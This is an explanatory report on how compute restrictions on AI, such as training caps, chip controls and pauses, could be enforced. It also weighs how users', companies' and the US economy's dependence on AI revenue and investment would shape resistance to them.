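# Commercial demand for AI and the enforcement of limits on computing power

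## Computing power and the ways to restrict it

Companies build AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, then run the finished systems for customers on the same kinds of chip. This computing power is usually called *compute*, and a *compute restriction* is any rule that limits who may hold it, how much they may hold, or what they may use it for. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, some AI companies paused parts of their own development in 2026, and researchers have drafted treaties that would ban training any model above a set size.

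All of these rules apply to a product in very high demand. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Whether that demand hinders a limit depends a good deal on the limit, because some would reduce sales and others would barely affect them.

### Training, inference and the units

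An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a chip multiplies the input by those numbers, adds up the results and repeats the process layer by layer. AI chips do a huge number of these calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total work in a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Proposals set limits in both units, which are easy to confuse.

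*Training* is the computation that sets the model's parameters. The model processes a batch of examples, the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats for weeks across thousands of chips. *Inference* is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a request. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but answering many requests also takes a lot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collected company estimates that put inference at 60 to 90 percent of AI work. Those estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to today's split, but they show that inference was already the larger share.

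The same chips can train models and serve customers (inference) because both jobs consist mostly of the same multiplications. An operator switches a cluster from one to the other by loading different software. The two jobs do have somewhat different hardware needs. Chips that train one model together need fast links because they must exchange updates constantly, while small groups of chips can handle separate customer requests. Inference also depends more on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, the kind that multi-step AI assistants need, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. So the commercial value of a stock of chips can rise faster than its FLOP count.

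Since chips differ in speed, rules need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022 at about $34,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. For the H100, that gives 989 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by bits makes ratings comparable across precisions, because a chip performs roughly twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones and so has about the same TPP.

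### From the designer to the customer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own AI chips, but most of them own no chip factory. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and TSMC joins it to the processor in a finished package.

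These suppliers make good profits, and the designer makes much larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that the components in the chips of four large designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, including fabrication, packaging, memory and assembly but not the data centres around the chips. Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter to October 2026 was 74.8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so the cost of its products took only about a quarter of its revenue. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue. Nvidia has also tied its suppliers to further growth through supply and capacity commitments, which stood at $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. It attributed most of the latest rise to multi-year memory contracts.

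The chips then go to data-centre operators. Of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, and $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to this second group had almost tripled in a year. That suggests ownership is spreading beyond the hyperscalers, although the sales figures don't show how many buyers are in the group.

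Cloud providers make money by renting out the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this market outside China, and most major AI developers either belonged to one of the three or had a compute partnership with one. Compute is the main expense for developers. Epoch AI found that it made up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies that had published a breakdown. Developers recover what they can through subscriptions or by charging for each token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Customers gain only if the answers are worth more to them than the price they pay.

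Some companies fill more than one role. Google, for example, designs its own chips, runs them in its own data centres, trains models on them and sells the results. Separate rules for cloud providers and developers may therefore both apply to the same firm.

### Why compute is a point of control

Sastry and colleagues argue that a government seeking to limit AI development would do better to target chips than data, algorithms, researchers or trained models. Their first reason is that developers have made models more capable largely by using more compute, with the amount used for notable models doubling about every six months since 2010. They also point to four properties of chips that the other inputs lack.

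Large clusters are detectable. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and they sit in industrial buildings that need permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut off its network link or power, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once people have downloaded it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed, while there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. Finally, few suppliers make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced ones at about 90 percent.

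That last property is probably the most important, because it can be used before the chips are dispersed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards and, in the worst case, halt production, since only a handful of plants would have to stop. They assess technical feasibility but not commercial or legal resistance. Huawei is already an exception to the concentration. It made about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain, which it developed after US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

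Detection is also limited because a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. A deeper problem is that FLOP counts measure the amount of computation, and the capability achievable with a given amount keeps rising. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in two years, and a fixed limit would allow steadily stronger systems. They propose also restricting research into better algorithms, which they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. Without some such step, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would subject more and smaller owners to the limits.

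### Five restrictions and a reporting rule

A **cap on one training run** limits the total FLOP that may go into a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, builds on the same scheme. Companies could still own millions of chips and sell access to existing models, but they could not train the next, larger model. This restriction best protects current services, but it is hard to check because someone has to establish what the chips are doing. It also assumes that existing models are safe to run. *The Closing Window* notes that inference would need monitoring too if developers had already built a catastrophically dangerous model.

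A **cap on chips in one place** limits computing speed. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, and chips in different buildings would count as together if a fast enough network joined them. Larger clusters could keep operating at declared sites open to inspectors. The burden on a large cloud company would mostly be intrusive monitoring, while a small owner might have to move its hardware into someone else's data centre.

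Under a **cap on chip production**, governments limit how many new chips factories may make. This restricts both training and inference, and it reduces the revenue of every firm from ASML to the cloud provider. That may be why it is rare even in proposals. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track production and two would cap it. A production cap also does not affect existing chips, and the five largest designers had already shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025.

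An **export control** restricts which countries may buy chips. The US government tightened its rules on China in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. These rules limit where chips can go but don't cap the world's total supply. As long as buyers elsewhere want more chips than they can get, a seller shut out of China can find other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, even though the controls were in force throughout. Export controls also don't, by themselves, stop a foreign company from renting chips that stay abroad.

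A **pause** stops an activity for a time. It can cover one company or a whole industry, and all development or only part of it, such as the training of the largest models. Unlike a cap, which permits everything below a set limit, a pause needs no limit, but it does require a decision about when to start again. A company can pause on its own, but an industry-wide pause among rivals who don't trust each other needs much the same enforcement measures as a cap, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments set up a "pause button" in advance, made up of chip registries, inspections and limits on the links between chips.

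Of the five, only export controls are in force between states on a large scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that they depend on tools, such as on-chip metering, that do not yet exist in a reliable enough form.

Governments have also set compute thresholds that trigger duties without capping computing power. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, among other duties, but may still train and sell it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and single-site clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second,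 or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such rules place little burden on the industry, but they give a government practice in measuring computing power, which it would need to enforce a cap on training runs.

### From chips to training time

Limits on chips and limits on training runs are connected by one multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

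An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips are idle part of the time, until data or results from other chips arrive, and 40 percent of peak is a reasonable assumption, which leaves 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach the same total in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

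| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles peak performance, and 50 percent utilization. Under these assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. That is still slow enough to make a prohibited run impractical, which is the purpose of their limit, but the margin is smaller than the first calculation implies.

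Developers have increased every term in the formula. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33 percent from longer runs and 27 percent from better chips. A limit in H100-equivalents restricts the number and speed of chips together but not the length of a run, so a violator could still make up for some of its missing hardware by training for months. A violator with 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in three days, and that many chips is about one in 2,000 of the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025.

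## Three kinds of economic dependence on AI

How hard people resist a limit on chips or training runs will depend largely on who loses from it and how much. Economic dependence on AI is the loss that users, companies or a whole economy would suffer if AI services or AI investment stopped. Heavy use and heavy dependence don't always go together. A billion people may use a chatbot for tasks they could easily do another way, while a lender who has never used it could lose a lot of money if the company that makes it stops growing.

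Users depend on AI services that already exist. AI companies and the people who finance them depend on future growth, because they have borrowed money and signed contracts based on sales they expect. A national economy depends on investment in AI, which pays builders and suppliers and makes shareholders richer. A restriction on AI can hurt one group badly and barely affect another, but people arguing about slowing AI often lump them all together as "the economy".

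### What users would lose

Generative AI has spread quickly. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of people and 37 percent of workers in the United States used it in August 2025. ChatGPT alone now has roughly 1.2 billion weekly users, calculated from figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The article reports that OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million customers pay and that they make up 8.5 percent of weekly users.

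The ING economist Knightley (2026) notes in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that bank data suggest only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Most people can use a free version, so revenue is a poor measure of what consumers would lose without these tools.

Businesses pay far more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), its prospectus shows 11,900 corporate customers that each bring in over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. More than half of the Fortune 500 spend that much, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), but $100,000 is a small expense for a company of that size.

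Surveys also suggest that most firms use AI lightly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, follows the Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms. The share of firms that report using AI keeps rising and tends to be higher among large firms. That share doesn't measure how much firms use AI, and other surveys find that use remains shallow. The note also compares productivity growth in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, but this pattern has stayed fairly constant over time, so AI doesn't obviously explain it.

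Controlled experiments find gains on individual tasks, but a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster may not raise the firm's output by 10 percent if the bottleneck is testing or sales. Firms have also often needed years to reorganise around a new technology. As of mid-2026, the typical firm would probably lose some speed and convenience if its AI tools vanished, but little measurable output. Software developers, who use the tools most, would lose more.

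That could change as firms build AI into their systems. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in the industry, lists reasons a firm might find it hard to leave a provider, including months of engineering work, prompts and tests written for one model, and multi-year contracts. Most of these obstacles tie a firm to one supplier rather than to AI in general, and events in 2026 suggest that firms can switch providers fairly easily. OpenAI released new models, cut prices and grew its revenue by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140 percent to about 47 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A restriction that took one provider offline would therefore harm users much less than one that took all of them offline.

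### What companies and lenders have bet on

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying that by four gives a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of about $68 billion. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come mostly from unnamed people who know what it told investors. These people put its revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion and its run rate at about $50 billion.

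Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion in late September, also from unnamed sources. The lower figure now looks better supported. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a Reuters source said in October that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate had not changed two months later, and that quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's projections.

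The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). The difference in losses is harder to explain by accounting. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and in the first half of the year its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so its customers covered slightly less than half of its operating costs.

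Anthropic has staked a great deal on growth through its contracts for computing power. It rents most of that power, and Tully counts $630 billion of commitments in seven agreements with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others. About 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Other totals drawn from the prospectus range from over $500 billion in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), presumably because they include different agreements.

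Anthropic would need six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter pace to cover the non-cancellable part alone. The payments are spread over up to a decade, and the company has raised money to meet them. It held $122 billion before it sold shares in November 2026, and it expected to raise another $105 billion from that sale and a concurrent private placement. Together these would cover about half of the $441 billion, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors.

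Shareholders have made a similar bet. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised revenue, which makes sense only if revenue grows several times over. Such valuations can change a lot without any change in the product. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that after a company briefing and a 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. Two weeks later the shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above the offer price.

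Lenders and leasing firms share the risk but little of the gain. SpaceX, for instance, has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Shareholders can wait out a bad year, but lenders need their payments on schedule. If the payments stop, lenders may be left with hardware that has lost much of its value.

The useful life of AI chips is disputed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* puts it at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year over six years. If the chips last only three years, the true cost is $20 billion a year. Assuming the shorter life, the paper calculates that by 2030 the industry will earn at least $1.5 trillion a year less than it needs, about twice the $800 billion shortfall that the consultancy Bain estimated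 in September 2025.

That calculation needs some caution because the claim that chips physically fail within three years relies heavily on one anonymous Google engineer, and the paper predicted that model capabilities would level off, which they have not done. The paper's argument that chips become obsolete is stronger. Nvidia's GB200 ran models four to five times faster than the H100 from two years earlier, so an old chip can still work but cost too much to run.

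### How deep the demand goes

Some of the money AI companies spend on computing power comes from their suppliers. Critics call this circular financing. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer buys the supplier's products, and the supplier records the sales as revenue.

In a recent example, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private placement at the offer price, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. All of them sell chips, memory, manufacturing or cloud services, and several stand to gain business if Anthropic expands.

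*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* describes a precedent for this worry. In the late 1990s, makers of telecommunications equipment lent their customers billions of dollars to buy it. When the customers failed, the loans went bad, and it became clear that the manufacturers had funded much of the apparent demand themselves. Sceptics of the AI boom argue that, similarly, a few developers funded by their own suppliers account for much of the demand for compute, and that orders would collapse if the suppliers stopped investing.

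Anthropic's contracts allow a rough test of this view. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic will also spend about $114.5 billion with Google, which has committed up to $40 billion. Even if both companies invest the full amounts and Anthropic spends each company's money entirely on that company's contract, the investments would pay for only about 30 percent of the Amazon contract and 35 percent of the Google one.

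Most of the money must therefore come from elsewhere, and in 2026 paying customers began to supply it. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. In late 2025 it had earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power. So customers now cover the current computing costs of at least one large developer. OpenAI, which still loses more than a dollar for each dollar it earns, fits the sceptics' description better.

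It is less clear whether demand is high enough to support the current rate of building. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. Nvidia took in four times as much from data centres in a quarter that ended a month later. The comparison is crude, because many other companies also make money using those chips, and each chip brings in revenue for several years. But a gap that large suggests that buyers are making a large share of their purchases for customers they expect but do not yet have. If those customers don't appear, the buyers will have built too much, regardless of who financed whom.

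### What a national economy would lose

US gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year, according to the first official estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent. That figure alone doesn't show how much AI contributed to GDP growth, because it includes imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP.

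GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. ColoradoBiz gives the example of an American-made truck that sells for $50,000 and contains $10,000 of foreign parts, which adds $40,000 to GDP. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia.

Estimates of AI's share of US growth therefore range from nearly all of it to almost none. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in technology and software, without subtracting imports. According to Gizmodo (2026), Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in all of 2025, and cited imports as a major reason.

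Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computer equipment. Their results vary widely, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth before the adjustment and only 0.14 points after it. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after the adjustment, about a third of the total 2.1 percent growth.

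Knightley gets a similar share over a longer period. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software accounted for 44 percent of US growth, or 36 percent once he deducts net imports. He estimates AI's share at about a third, since some of that investment has nothing to do with AI. The third quarter looked more like late 2025. On revised figures, AI investment added about as much to GDP as AI imports subtracted, according to the economics blog Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). A third is the best current estimate over a full year, but the contribution can almost disappear in a quarter when companies import a lot of hardware.

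In one respect, the estimate overstates what the country would lose if AI projects stopped. These projects compete with others for workers, parts and credit, and some of the others would resume. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Baker (2026) points to businesses that can't find construction workers and to falling investment in structures other than data centres.

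It also leaves out what shareholders spend. Knightley calculates that American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT, and assumes they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That comes to about $500 billion over three and a half years, and the current rate of spending equals about 0.44 percent of GDP. He credits the entire rise to AI, but share prices would surely have risen somewhat without it, so the true effect is smaller.

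Falling share prices would have the reverse effect, because shareholders would spend less even if construction carried on. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth failed to grow in 2026, which would take a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December. That reduction is close to the whole net contribution of AI investment to growth in the first quarter.

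### Three switches

Suppose a government could freeze the training of frontier models, stop the sale of new AI chips, or turn off the AI services people already use. Each measure would take effect immediately and worldwide, and everyone would comply.

| Switch | Users | AI companies and lenders | US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze frontier training | Keep today's services but get no better models | Save training costs, lose expected growth, still owe for contracted capacity | Small direct loss, with a larger one if share prices fall |
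| Stop new chip sales | Keep today's services but face shortages as demand grows | Chip makers lose most of their revenue, while owners of existing chips can charge more | Less construction, but also fewer imports |
| Turn off existing services | Lose the services at once | Lose their AI revenue and still owe rent and interest | Lost output, defaults and falling share prices |

A cap on the size of training runs resembles the training freeze, while production caps and export controls resemble a partial stop to chip sales. None of these measures is meant to turn off existing services, so the number of ChatGPT users is a weak argument against a training cap.

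**Freezing training** would leave ChatGPT and Claude running as before. Their makers might even have more cash at first, because they could stop paying for training or use the training chips to serve customers. But they would lose the chance to sell something better. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI systems to speed up the development of their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A worldwide freeze would hold back the strongest rivals too, but developers with weaker models could keep training until they caught up. Competition would then push prices down.

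How much investors would lose from a freeze depends on whether they expect growth to come mainly from wider use of existing models or from better ones. Many firms still use AI lightly and could find new uses for existing models for years. If wider use accounts for most of the expected growth, a freeze would cost investors fairly little. If better models account for most of it, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the $441 billion of capacity it can't cancel, which would also hurt the cloud companies and lenders behind that capacity. Share prices reflect both expectations, so they don't show how much growth investors expect from each. Investors can change their minds quickly, as they did in October and November, and a freeze would be a much stronger reason to do so than a company briefing was.

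**Stopping chip sales** would hurt suppliers immediately. Nvidia would lose most of its revenue but still be bound by its commitments to its own suppliers. Users would be affected later, when demand outgrew the fixed stock of chips and providers had to raise prices or ration access. If chips wear out within three years, most of today's capacity would be gone by 2030, and the measure would gradually become a shutdown of services. Obsolescence would no longer matter much, because no newer chips would compete with the old ones, so a lender that held working chips as security might gain.

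The United States would lose construction work, but lower imports would offset much of the effect on its GDP. Taiwan and South Korea would have no such offset, because they sell many of the chips and much of the memory that Americans import.

**Turning off existing services** would harm all three groups. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the $27 billion they now take in each quarter but still owe rent and interest. More than a billion people would have to go back to search engines, colleagues and their own drafts. Going by the productivity data, total output might not fall very far today, but some employers no longer have the staff to do the work without AI. According to a count that Knightley quotes, US companies had cited AI in 112,713 announced job cuts by August 2026, 24 percent of the total. Some may have blamed AI to please investors, but those that did replace people would have to hire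 and train staff before the work could resume.

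## Does dependence drive capability growth?

Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and it plans to achieve that growth by continuing to build better models. The same pattern may hold across the industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute makes AI better. If the loop is strong, anyone who wants to slow AI development has to consider AI's buyers as well as its developers.

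Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay more for better models.
2. That revenue, or the expectation of it, pays for compute.
3. More compute yields better models.
4. Competition punishes a company that stands still.

Without the last one, a company could keep its customers' money as profit and leave its model as it is.

People in this debate tend to confuse the claim that demand makes capabilities grow faster with the claim that capabilities would keep growing without it. Both can be true, because demand can speed up growth that would otherwise continue more slowly.

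Dependence on AI also differs from demand for better AI. An accountant might struggle to work without today's Claude but not want a stronger version. Her subscription still helps pay for one, because Anthropic spends subscription revenue on developing stronger models.

### What customers pay for

AI companies' revenue has jumped when their products got much better. In 2022, when GPT-3 was still a niche product, OpenAI earned about $28 million. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and GPT-4 a few months later, and OpenAI's run rate reached $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suggest that something similar happened with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over many steps. They date the change to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

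People catching up with existing technology could also explain both jumps. ChatGPT, for instance, let anyone use a familiar kind of model through a chat window. You and Bye call this diffusion and think it has mattered a great deal alongside technical progress. They write that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow.

Spending by Anthropic's existing customers provides a partial test. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, meaning that for every $100 a group of customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. The rate excludes new customers. But Anthropic released several new models during the year, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase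 came from better models and how much from firms learning to use AI.

Many users may be content with what they have. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and most firms use AI lightly. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might make lasting profits, Narayanan and Kapur add that a growing share of tasks doesn't need the best model, because open-weight models do them well enough.

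These contented users matter less than one would expect from their number, because most of the money comes from elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each spend at least $10 million, which comes to at least $2.5 billion in total. A firm that leaves agents to work on software for hours has a good reason to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, since an engineer may have to spend time fixing each one. So a fairly small group of heavy users could keep paying for better models after everyone else had stopped caring about improvements.

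### Who pays for the chips

The sources of funding for Anthropic's research changed greatly between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's spending in both periods. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic took in $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion of it on running Claude for paying customers. That left about $140 million toward at least $1.2 billion of compute for training, research and internal use. Customers therefore covered at most about 12 percent of that compute, and investors covered the rest.

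In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion of revenue left after paying the costs of serving its customers, and it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for development. The revenue left over was now more than twice that spending, but salaries, marketing and fees to sales partners used up the rest.

The premise that revenue pays for compute has only recently become true of Anthropic. Before that, the company bought compute based on the revenue it expected. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so the chips it used in the boom of early 2026 came from orders placed when it was earning far less.

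Its lenders took a similar risk. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company set up to finance Google-designed chips for Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it. Anthropic's payments reduce the debt, and if they fall short, the chip supplier Broadcom has to cover the shortfall up to a fixed maximum. By summer 2027 the lenders should have paid out about $24 billion.

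When companies buy compute so far ahead, their compute spending and revenue can grow at different rates. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was almost 80 percent more than in the second quarter, while revenue rose by less than 50 percent. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70.

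Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called computing power the company's biggest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances. But if a company buys too little, customers who can't get enough capacity go to a rival. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

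Companies can also pay for AI with money they earn elsewhere. Google and Meta make most of theirs from advertising. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. Until recently the largest of these companies could cover such spending from their profits, whether or not anyone bought AI from them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now each spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so they need outside money, and the people who provide it will eventually want to see paying customers.

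A government that wanted AI for its army or intelligence services might not care about customers, because it could pay for the chips for a large programme out of taxes. But matching what private companies now spend would take a political commitment with few precedents in peacetime. Those five companies' capital spending came to 2.3 percent of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, and Understanding AI describes the build-out as much bigger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

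### Where the computing power goes

Developers have made models more capable largely by using more compute, which is a premise of the case for controlling chips. But much of the world's AI compute is not used to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

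Inside these companies, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. One could argue that popular products therefore slow capability growth, because a chip that is answering a customer isn't training the next model. The available figures put development well ahead of customers:

| Company and period | Serving users | Training, research and internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion (31%) | $4 billion (69%) | Epoch AI |
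| OpenAI, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion (40%) | $4.1 billion (60%) | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most $2.4 billion (27%) for paying customers and $0.6 billion (7%) for free users | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | Tom's Hardware |

These are estimates, and the earlier ones rely on press reports. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't explain in the prospectus how it divides that resource. But in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists compute allocation as one of three measurements it wants to make public.

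Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold. Its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold and its spending on compute for development grew about fivefold, so development's share of the two combined rose from about half to two-thirds. Anthropic made this shift while it had too little capacity to meet customer demand. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that stricter usage limits and frequent outages were pushing some customers to competitors. Anthropic evidently accepted some lost sales in order to have a better model the following year.

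It could afford to, because each dollar it spent on running Claude for customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. Serving customers takes chips away from research for a few months, since new capacity is slow to arrive, but over a year or two the revenue pays for many more chips than serving customers uses.

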